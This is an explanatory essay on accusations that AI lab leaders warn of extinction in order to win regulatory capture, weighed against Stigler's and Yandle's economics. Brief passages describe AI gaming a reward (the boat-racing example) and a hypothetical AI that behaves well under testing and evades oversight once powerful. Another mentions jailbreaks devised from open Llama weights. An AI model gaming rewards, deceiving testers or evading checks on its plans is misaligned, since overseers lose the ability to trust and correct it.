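# The Charge That AI Lab Leaders Warn of Extinction to Capture Regulation

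## The warnings, the companies and what regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture is economists' term for regulation that comes to serve the industry it covers, or the largest firms in that industry, rather than the public. Since 2023, some investors, officials and commentators, most on the American right and many from the technology industry, have accused the heads of the leading AI companies of seeking it. Those executives say publicly that advanced AI could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to control its future. Their critics reply that these warnings help their companies, because a frightened government will write rules that rich companies can afford to follow but new ones can't.

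The accusation relies on two works of economics, one from 1971 and one from 1983. Neither fits the AI case as well as the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests.

### The companies and the 2023 statement

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. This story mainly involves three of them. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Google DeepMind dates from 2023, when Google merged its in-house research group with DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was Google DeepMind's chief executive at the time and is now its chair. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it with colleagues who had left OpenAI, including his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president.

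All three already had rich and powerful backers in 2023. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) listed Microsoft among OpenAI's investors and Google's parent, Alphabet, among Anthropic's. The sums have grown enormously since. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile column for The Blaze, puts Anthropic's value at its November 2026 stock-market debut at roughly $1.5 trillion. These executives and their shareholders have a great deal to gain from favourable rules.

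The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Altman, Hassabis, and Dario and Daniela Amodei all signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and technology chief Mira Murati, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Microsoft's technology chief Kevin Scott. Many signatories had no lab to protect, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

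Meta was the major company missing from the signatories. The nonprofit itself noted this in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had not signed.

The sentence contains no policy and mentions no licence, agency or law, so connecting it with regulation means looking at what the same people said elsewhere. Vipra and Korinek record that the chief executives of Google and OpenAI both asked for more government regulation that year. Even without a bill to point to, the Los Angeles Times asked in the full headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the statement was a marketing ploy. In September 2026 the Associated Press was still asking what the companies had to gain, in a report that ABC News published as *Anthropic and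 OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

### The kinds of rule in dispute

People on both sides use "regulation" to mean quite different things, which vary mostly in how much power they give a government over a model.

Under a transparency law, a developer must publish its safety policies and report serious incidents, but the government cannot block a release. Under an audit requirement, an outsider either tests the model directly or checks whether the developer keeps its own promises. Pre-release approval is much stricter, because the government can test a model and block its release or use. Under licensing, the company itself needs permission, and may not do the work at all without it. Many proposals also include a coverage threshold, which exempts developers below a certain level of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), training cost or revenue.

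Actual proposals mix these. Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 combines risk assessments and independent audits with government authority to block training or release, according to the summary in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Arguments against the power to block do not count against the audits, and a critic of "the plan" may object to only one part of it.

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. It is being debated because there are so many AI bills. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer of 1,000 AI-related bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. Preemption can replace many sets of duties with one set or with none, and a company's view of it will depend a good deal on which it expects.

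Much of the quarrel is about open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, as Meta did with its Llama models in 2023. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Open-weight models are cheap competition for companies that sell access to closed models, and they are hard to regulate. Vipra and Korinek describe how programmers used Llama's published weights to devise attacks that got around the safety restrictions in ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. An open-weight developer also cannot obey a rule that requires developers to monitor or withdraw a model after release, even if the rule sounds neutral.

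### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The theory behind the charge goes back to George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state has one resource that no private firm shares, the power to coerce, and he listed four ways in which an industry can profit from it:

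- The state can hand over money. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, some of it for flights that carried no mail.
- It can keep new competitors out.
- It can hold back substitutes and encourage complements. Butter producers would like to see less margarine and more bread.
- It can fix prices, so that firms already in the market do not undercut one another.

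Stigler expected that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Would-be truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for new certificates while the number of licensed carriers fell.

Stigler argued that oil refiners chose import quotas over a cash subsidy because they would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Suppose a government pays ten refiners a total of $100 million a year. Each gets $10 million, until the money attracts ten more refiners and the share drops to $5 million. A limit on entry prevents this. The quota on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the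 industry.

Voters put up with it because each of them loses so little. Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans comes to about $25 each, and hardly anyone will study oil policy, let alone organise, over $25. The refiners had good reason to do both. Stigler observed that a politician who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while the public he protected barely notices. Parties need votes and resources, and an industry can provide both. An essay in ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small, compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

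Stigler's account differs from the popular picture of capture, in which Congress sets up an honest agency and the industry slowly corrupts it with lunches and job offers. He held that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", so the agency was not honest to begin with. He compared economists who scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railroads to people who scold a grocery chain for selling groceries. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article did not use the phrase "regulatory capture". The charge against the AI labs is closer to Stigler's account than to the popular picture, because critics allege that the companies are acquiring a regulator while legislators are still writing the rules, rather than corrupting an existing one.

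Stigler's theory fits their argument awkwardly in another respect. It explained how an industry gains at the expense of its customers and of outsiders, but within the industry he expected politics to favour small firms. The oil quotas gave the smallest refiners import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A coverage threshold that exempts small AI developers looks more like this pattern than like a conspiracy by the largest companies.

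His account of the railroads fits the critics' case better. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. An established industry was using a rule that resembled a safety measure to cripple a cheaper substitute. The critics' complaint about AI has the same form, with closed models in place of the railroads and open-weight models in place of the trucks.

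Stigler tested part of his general theory on the licensing of eleven occupations, asking whether states licensed an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more urban. Over half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket lists as the article's first weakness that Stigler "overclaims". His Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman kept the main insight in a less absolute form. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman accepts that a rule may on balance improve health or safety and still burden small firms more, as drug approval does. This milder version seems the right one to apply to the AI debate, because it allows for a rule that the public needs and that the incumbents, the firms already established in the market, also like.

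### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler said little about moral campaigners. Bruce Yandle discussed them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he wrote while executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 Yandle had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He had looked forward to teaching the regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, people from the affected industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in removing the rules.

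Yandle found his explanation in the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to drink. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the legal competition for one day a week. Regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer. In one of Yandle's older cases, the weavers of thirteenth-century London got a provision into Magna Carta that required all cloth in the realm to have the same dimensions as London's.

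This adds to Stigler's theory a reason for the public to support rules that enrich private interests. Yandle thought that such efforts succeed best where there is a large public concern, like alcohol, whose "solution" also shifts resources from one group to another. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called his theory "crude", though by then economists and lawyers had applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement.

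The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's labels, "Baptists" and "bootleggers", to AI in 2023. Yandle did not assume that the Baptists were lying, and the existence of bootleggers is not evidence of whether drink is harmful. He also treated the two groups as separate. The head of an AI lab who sincerely fears the technology and also sells it would belong to both, a case that Yandle's essay does not discuss.

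### The charge as a chain of four claims

With this in hand, the accusation comes apart into four claims, each of which someone could accept while doubting the next:

1. The warnings serve an interest: the lab leaders or their companies stand to gain if people believe them.
2. The warnings produce regulation: legislators pass rules that they would not otherwise have passed.
3. The regulation raises barriers: complying is harder for a new or small developer than for an established one.
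4. The barriers profit the companies that asked for them.

Dickinson, a law professor who prefers to leave new technology to the common law, conflates the four when he warns that companies calling for regulation also help shape it, and so "convert public fears into private moats".

Vipra and Korinek give the usual explanation for the third claim. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it is no lower for a small firm than for a large one. If safety paperwork and testing cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. They add that OpenAI's suggestions for regulation would favour established firms whatever the intentions behind them. The third claim can therefore be true even if every warning is honest.

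The fourth also requires the firm to benefit on balance. Economists speak of "raising rivals' costs" when a firm supports a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, but the firm still has to comply. It comes out ahead only if the reduced competition is worth more to it than the cost of compliance and any delay to its own products. It is not obvious that frontier labs would. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly even without regulation, because training costs so much and running a trained model costs so little, but that competition behind the frontier is intense. If they are right, a rule that covers only the largest models shields the labs from few rivals, while one that also covers smaller and open-weight developers shields them from many.

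In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) distinguishes the charge of regulatory capture from two suspicions that often accompany it, then rejects all three. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, since a machine capable of exterminating humanity must also be capable of office work. The second is that they distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The warnings could serve either purpose even if Congress never passed a law, but the charge of capture fails unless regulation is enacted and the right companies profit from it.

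## Who makes the charge and what exactly it alleges

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, made the charge early and at length, and supplied much of its vocabulary. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the public fear of AI a "moral panic" and said that some company heads stood to gain a cartel from it. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the essay on 6 June 2023, a week after the *Statement on AI Risk* and three weeks after Altman proposed licensing to a Senate committee.

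David Sacks made the charge against Anthropic by name in October 2025, when he was advising the White House. AI researchers and writers on the left have made versions of it too. The accusers disagree on many points, including whether anyone is lying.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Most of the essay is a case for optimism about AI, and only a few paragraphs are about regulation. Andreessen thinks every important new technology has set off a panic. He grants that a panic can start with a legitimate concern and that some technologies have had bad results, but he thinks hysteria makes the real problems harder to deal with. He then argues that the two groups from Yandle's theory are using the panic over AI.

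His Baptists are "true believer social reformers" who think that only new laws can prevent a disaster. He is sure they would pass a polygraph test. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors and shielded it from start-ups and open source (his and others' looser term for open-weight models). He compares such a cartel to the "too big to fail" banks. He names none of the executives.

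Andreessen's charge is harsher than Yandle's theory, which doesn't depend on the bootleggers' character. In the essay on a16z's site, Andreessen calls the bootleggers cynical, manipulative and venal, turning a theory about why certain laws pass into an accusation against people. He also suspects some of the Baptists. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading AI panic is "probably a Bootlegger", referring to people at universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers. Jacobs also objected that Andreessen, who gets richer if AI succeeds, never asks about his own motives.

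Andreessen says that the bootleggers usually win, because they are practised operators and the Baptists are naive. His one example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but he says the banks co-opted the law and are now "much, much larger" than in 2008. Their growth is thin evidence for this, because a bank can grow after a law it didn't write, and these banks might have grown just as fast without it. Stigler could at least show how many import rights each oil refiner received.

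In a podcast interview the next month, Andreessen explained more of the mechanism. He said big companies want a barrier that forces anyone in AI to have "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" (Fortune, 2023). Vipra and Korinek make this fixed-cost argument more carefully.

Andreessen allows that the Baptists might be right about the danger and still serve as cover for the bootleggers, so he also disputes the danger itself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He adds that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. His case against regulation depends heavily on this part of the essay, because if the danger is real, a rule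 that happens to enrich OpenAI may still be worth having.

Andreessen then turns to the Baptists' motives. He suggests that some are paid to be "doomers" and that others have joined an apocalypse cult. Those who build AI while warning about it may be boasting, he adds, because confessing guilt for an invention is a dramatic way to claim credit for it. But this puts builders of AI among the Baptists, when he has already put the heads of AI companies among the bootleggers. He does not say in the essay whether he thinks Altman or Amodei believes his own warnings.

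He proposes a five-part plan instead. Big AI companies should build as fast as they can, without protection from competition. Governments should neither obstruct nor help start-ups. Open source should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI to defend against threats ranging from AI misuse to disease. The West should achieve "absolute global dominance" in AI over China. He thinks existing criminal law is enough to deal with misuse, since hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes.

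Andreessen does not object here to the labs' size or speed. The plan would have let OpenAI continue exactly as it was in 2023. The clause on open source is much more demanding than the rest, because it seems to rule out even a transparency law if that law applied to a company like Meta.

Andreessen and his firm later directed the charge at a wider set of organizations. *The Little Tech Agenda*, on Andreessen's Substack, pmarca, alleges that dominant companies in general start small and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them". A later article on a16z's site applies the Baptist and bootlegger labels to advocacy groups that campaign on AI. It alleges that these groups rely mainly on fear and take money from philanthropic networks and established corporations that gain from weaker competition.

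### The meetings with Biden officials

In 2023 Andreessen predicted a cartel. In 2024 he began saying that Biden administration officials had told him of a plan for one.

Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz made an early version of the charge in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reports their complaint that Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil exporters' cartel. The order made developers of very large models report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but it did not require a licence. The two men said they had warned officials that regulating the technology, rather than its uses, might lead to a ban on some kinds of mathematics. By their account, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same again.

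In November Andreessen told a more alarming story to the podcaster Joe Rogan. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said that officials expected two or three large companies under government control, and had told him not even to found start-ups because the government would not let them succeed. He said he had left and endorsed Donald Trump. In December he described the same meetings to Bari Weiss of The Free Press, in which he was a small early investor. TechCrunch (2024) quotes a line from that interview, "don't fund AI startups".

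These versions do not contradict one another outright, but in July Andreessen was still asking whether the officials wanted a cartel or just didn't understand what they were doing. That question is odd if they had told him their plan in person a few months earlier.

Nobody has independently confirmed Andreessen's account. TechCrunch pointed out that the public did not know whom he had met or how the others would recall the conversation. Altman disputed the account when Weiss asked him about it. According to TechCrunch, he said he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard officials propose to let only a few companies build AI. His denial does not count for much, because he was not necessarily in the same meetings as Andreessen and he runs one of the companies that such a plan would have favoured. Weiss also asked him about some start-ups' suspicion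 that OpenAI wanted barriers against them. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he answered that he wanted rules only for "new and untested" work at the frontier.

Horowitz partly supports the account of his partner, Andreessen. In a passage that appears in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, he recalls that the White House thought it knew start-ups would not be important and only a few companies would be able to field big models. That is a forecast about costs, and Vipra and Korinek had reached a similar forecast through ordinary economic reasoning. An official who believed it could well advise an investor to avoid AI start-ups without meaning to forbid them. This would explain a fair amount of what both men remember, though not the remarks about control and permission. MRC Free Speech America (2026),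 a conservative advocacy site, reports that Sacks has since called Andreessen's account "True", but nothing shows that Sacks was present.

If Andreessen's account is entirely accurate, it is good evidence that some officials were willing to accept a cartel, but much weaker evidence that the lab leaders issued warnings in order to get one. The officials in his account want a few large companies so that they can control them. He does not say that OpenAI or Google had asked for this, or that anyone's fear of extinction was behind it.

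### The exchange of October 2025

Sacks, another venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was less dismissive of the danger than Andreessen. In May 2025 he granted that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry, though he thought people had hyped it.

Five months later he responded to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) reproduces a speech Clark gave at a conference of AI insiders in Berkeley. He recalled seeing shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, turning on the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He called himself both an optimist about the technology and "deeply afraid" of it.

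Clark gave several reasons for the fear. Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it was aware of being a tool, and AI systems were already writing parts of the code for their successors. He also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat repeatedly circled through a high-score barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, instead of finishing the race. The program was no more alive than Andreessen's toaster, and it didn't need to hate its makers to pursue a goal they had not intended. The experiment does not show whether a much more capable system could do so on a scale that threatens humanity.

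The speech contained very little policy. Clark urged the public to force companies like his to share data on jobs, on mental health and child safety, and on misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended). He did not ask for a licence or for any power to block a model. He was urging the labs to tell more people what worried them, ask the public for its own concerns and write policy from the answers when he said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Out of context, a suspicious reader could take that remark for a plan to frighten voters into regulation.

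Sacks replied on X on 14 October. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his two main accusations, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) described the post as sharpening a frustration that had been building for months. 404 Media reported that Sacks also accused the company of pushing "woke AI".

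His first accusation is about intention, and in the two sentences he gives no evidence for it beyond the speech he was answering. The second is easier to check and looks overstated, because a single company, even with heavy lobbying, is unlikely to have been the main cause of the many bills that Frazier and Thierer counted that year.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas but acknowledged that they differed in others. Amodei gave a longer answer on 21 October, which Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) treats as a response to Sacks.

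Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, did not mention Sacks by name. Much of the statement is conciliatory. Amodei agreed with remarks by Vice President JD Vance, recalled Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI plan and cited its $200 million defence agreement. He then defended the company's record on regulation:

- Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of that exemption.
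- Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it offered no federal rules in their place. The Senate had voted the moratorium down by 99 to 1. He said the company would still prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.
- Start-ups were among its most important customers, tens of thousands of them, so it made no sense for Anthropic to harm them.

The exemption is the best of these replies, because a company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would be unlikely to propose excusing them from it. The point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Claude are customers, but Andreessen's complaint was about competitors, such as start-ups that train rival models. The exemption also does not help large companies that publish open-weight models. Amodei's statement does not address the accusation of fear-mongering, apart from a general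 promise to be honest about risks.

Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended Anthropic, so the investors were not all on one side. Nolan (2025) reported his support in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, published on the day of Amodei's statement.

### Researchers and critics on the left

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and teaches at Stanford, made much the same charge two years before Sacks, for reasons that had little to do with party politics. In October 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

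Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, replied on X that the charge did not fit him. He had left Google that spring to speak freely about the danger. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and did not doubt that Hinton was sincere. That concession limits the suspicion to people with a product to protect.

LeCun made the same distinction in a post to the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety. He accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of heavy corporate lobbying and attempted regulatory capture, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition. Together the two groups form the coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, though LeCun did not use those terms. The catastrophe he feared was a few companies controlling AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun said. LeCun worked for Meta at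 the time, and a strict law would have hit its open-weight models hardest.

LeCun returned to the subject in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When Senator Chris Murphy called for regulation, LeCun told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. He said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies to regulate open models out of existence. This goes further than his 2023 complaint because it questions the evidence as well as how companies use it.

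Critics on the left often make the opposite complaint. In an August 2023 article for Scientific American, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of existential risk draws regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and expanding surveillance. In the view of critics like these, companies that frighten people gain lighter scrutiny now, rather than protection from start-ups. This is close to the suspicion of distraction, which Alexander separates from the charge of capture. But a weak law chosen by the industry would still count as capture on any ordinary definition.

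As a result, an investor and a left-wing critic can both call the same transparency law capture, the investor because it burdens developers and the critic because it requires so little of them. But they should expect different behaviour from the labs. Andreessen should expect the labs to favour strict laws that only they can afford, while critics on the left should expect them to resist strict laws and welcome vague ones. Evidence that a lab had fought a strict bill would therefore support the critics on the left and count against Andreessen.

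### Three versions of the charge

The charge of "regulatory capture" covers at least three allegations. The insincerity version is that the lab leaders do not believe their own warnings. The exploitation version is that the companies use their leaders' fear, which may be sincere, to gain favourable rules. The effect version is that the rules would entrench the established companies whatever anyone's motive. The accusers' own words support the following matches between accuser and allegation, some more firmly than others.

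| Accuser | Insincerity | Exploitation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 essay | Implied | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen, account of the Biden meetings | No | No | Yes |
| Sacks, October 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Ng, 2023 | Implied of companies, denied of Hinton | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun, 2023 and 2025 | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Bender and Hanna, 2023 | Unclear | Yes, to divert regulators | No |
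| Vipra and Korinek, 2023 | No | No | Yes |

Whether the critics allege insincerity is the hardest part of the charge to establish. Andreessen never says that the chief executives are lying, but he says the Baptists would pass a polygraph and does not say the same of the bootleggers. Sacks's word, "fear-mongering", could describe a person who spreads a fear he really has. Sacks also granted in May that loss of control is a legitimate worry, so he cannot easily claim that Anthropic made it up and can consistently say, at most, that the company exaggerates.

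Establishing that a lab leader is insincere would require private evidence. Emails in which he laughed at the risks he described in public would be strong evidence, as would testimony from colleagues. Warnings that he gave before he had a company to protect, or that harmed his own interests, would be evidence against insincerity. The passion of a speech like Clark's is weak evidence of sincerity, since a competent liar could have written it too. Andreessen advises watching what the builders do rather than what they say, but that test is less decisive than he thinks. Someone who thinks the danger is nonsense would build AI, but so might someone who believes it is coming anyway and fears that less careful people will get there first.

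The charge of exploitation can be tested by comparing the rules the companies asked for with the rules that the danger they describe would call for. It would be evidence for the charge if a lab lobbied for duties that do little for safety but heavily burden open-weight rivals, or if it warned of catastrophe in public and sought exemptions for itself in private. Support for exempting small companies, or for rules that burden the lab more than anyone else, would be evidence against it.

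The charge cannot be disproved if accusers read a lab's support for a strict law as a wish for barriers, its support for a mild law as a wish for lenient treatment, and its silence as cunning. Andreessen asked the people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, and it is fair to ask him the same about his.

The effect version depends on the text of the laws and what happens in the market, not on anyone's state of mind, so neither Clark's sincerity nor Sacks's investment portfolio refutes it. High fixed costs without a coverage threshold would support it, as would duties that an open-weight developer cannot carry out, or a fall in the number of new developers after a law took effect. Duties that cost little to meet, a high threshold and a steady supply of new competitors would count against it. If it proves true of a bill, legislators can redraft the bill without first deciding whether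 Amodei is sincere.

The accusers tend to offer evidence for the effect version of the charge in language that suggests insincerity. Andreessen's story about the banks, even if he has the history right, is about what a law did, and it cannot show what any banker believed, let alone what the head of an AI company believes. Even if someone proved that every lab leader was lying, the accusers would still have to answer the warnings of outsiders like Hinton and Bengio.

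## Whether the lab leaders believe their warnings

The blogger Scott Alexander published the fullest reply to the insincerity version of the charge in an essay on 15 October 2026. He argues that AI experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as those inside them, that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and that the alleged plots, if anyone had hatched them, "would be incredibly dumb". He thinks this settles the matter. Most of his evidence holds up, but he overstates some of it, and it rebuts less of the charge than he thinks.

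### What they said before they had companies

Early evidence about Amodei comes from a conversation on 27 October 2013 between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the dangers of superintelligent machines, and three critics of its strategy. One of the critics, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had requested the meeting. Amodei was another, and MIRI (2014) lists him as a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He had no company and no job in the technology industry at the time.

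Alexander's claim that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" back then does not fit this conversation well. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei is mostly the sceptic. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that seems to make people happy while its makers test it, then covers the universe in smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei found this "a very strangely written AI", because a machine that could make people smile would need a detailed model of what makes them happy. He suggested that many "potentially world-ending AIs" would first make a disabling mistake about how the world works, so humanity would never face the threat. He also hoped people could read an AI's plans before acting on them, but Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to get round such checks.

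Still, he took the subject seriously. He accepted that an AI could in principle care only about making paper clips, and said that a system that planned around its users' reactions seemed dangerous to him. He had nothing to gain from arguing about the end of the world, and he was less worried than Yudkowsky. If anything, this supports his sincerity, since he seems to have reached his later views against his first instincts.

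Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he entered AI in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research and was working on the technology's risks by 2016. That year he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody penalised it for that. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, treats the paper as an early step towards more practical research. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he similarly thought in July 2017 that the most valuable safety research also helped with present-day problems. The paper shows an early interest in safety, but not a belief that AI might kill everyone. By this time he had worked in the industry for Baidu, then Google and then OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit, and his salary gave him a commercial stake, though a much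 smaller one than a founder's shares would have.

Alexander's best evidence about Amodei comes from inside OpenAI. In 2017 Amodei said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and wondered how to make them cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that the labs form a coalition, which might eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. By Hedley's account, which Alexander takes from the New Yorker, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Neither Amodei nor Brockman had voters or legislators to impress. The story supports Amodei's sincerity more than Brockman's, although Brockman signed OpenAI's public warning about superintelligence in November 2026. Each leader's sincerity therefore has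 to be judged separately.

Altman's record fits Alexander's claim better. In a blog post of February 2015, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he worried less about a malevolent machine than about one that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes out humanity in pursuit of another goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this passage. In a second post he called on governments to regulate the technology. He was then president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was not founded until December. He may already have had a lab in mind, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its research, which would be an unlikely start for someone planning to corner a market.

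Altman later began to play down the risk of extinction in public, as OpenAI grew and took on more investors. If his warnings had been insincere, one would expect him to have stressed the risk more, because a false alarm would have become more useful to him as he had more to protect.

Among DeepMind's leaders, Shane Legg left the clearest early record of concern about AI. He discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before he co-founded the company. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". By then he had a stake in the company, but it was a small start-up with little to sell, and there was no AI regulator to capture. Legg's statements are not evidence of what Hassabis believed.

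Altman and Legg described the danger before they had their businesses, which rules out the simplest form of the accusation, that the heads of rich companies made up a danger to protect those companies. But a blog post from 2015 cannot prove what Altman thinks now, since his beliefs may have changed.

### What researchers outside the labs believe

For outsiders' opinions, Alexander relies on a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It covers 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and over half of those who answered put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník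 velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, gives 1,489 answers to this question, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Alexander adds that 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous round, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 answered a question with the same wording, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median as 5% and their mean as 16.2%. The median therefore doubled from 5% to 10% in about a year, while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion in the middle of the group could have moved the median that far.

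Most researchers did not reply, which is an obvious weakness of the surveys. In 2023 the organisers reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the people they contacted answered at least one question, according to AI Impacts. In 2024 only about a tenth replied. The people who answer a questionnaire about the future of AI may well be the ones who worry about it. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says that its method is stronger than is usual for surveys of this kind and that it worked hard to limit this bias.

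If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, a sample split evenly between the two groups would come from a field in which only a quarter held the more worried view. Self-selection can be strong. An audience that chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question. But even a quarter of the field is many people, and most of them would gain nothing from a licence for OpenAI.

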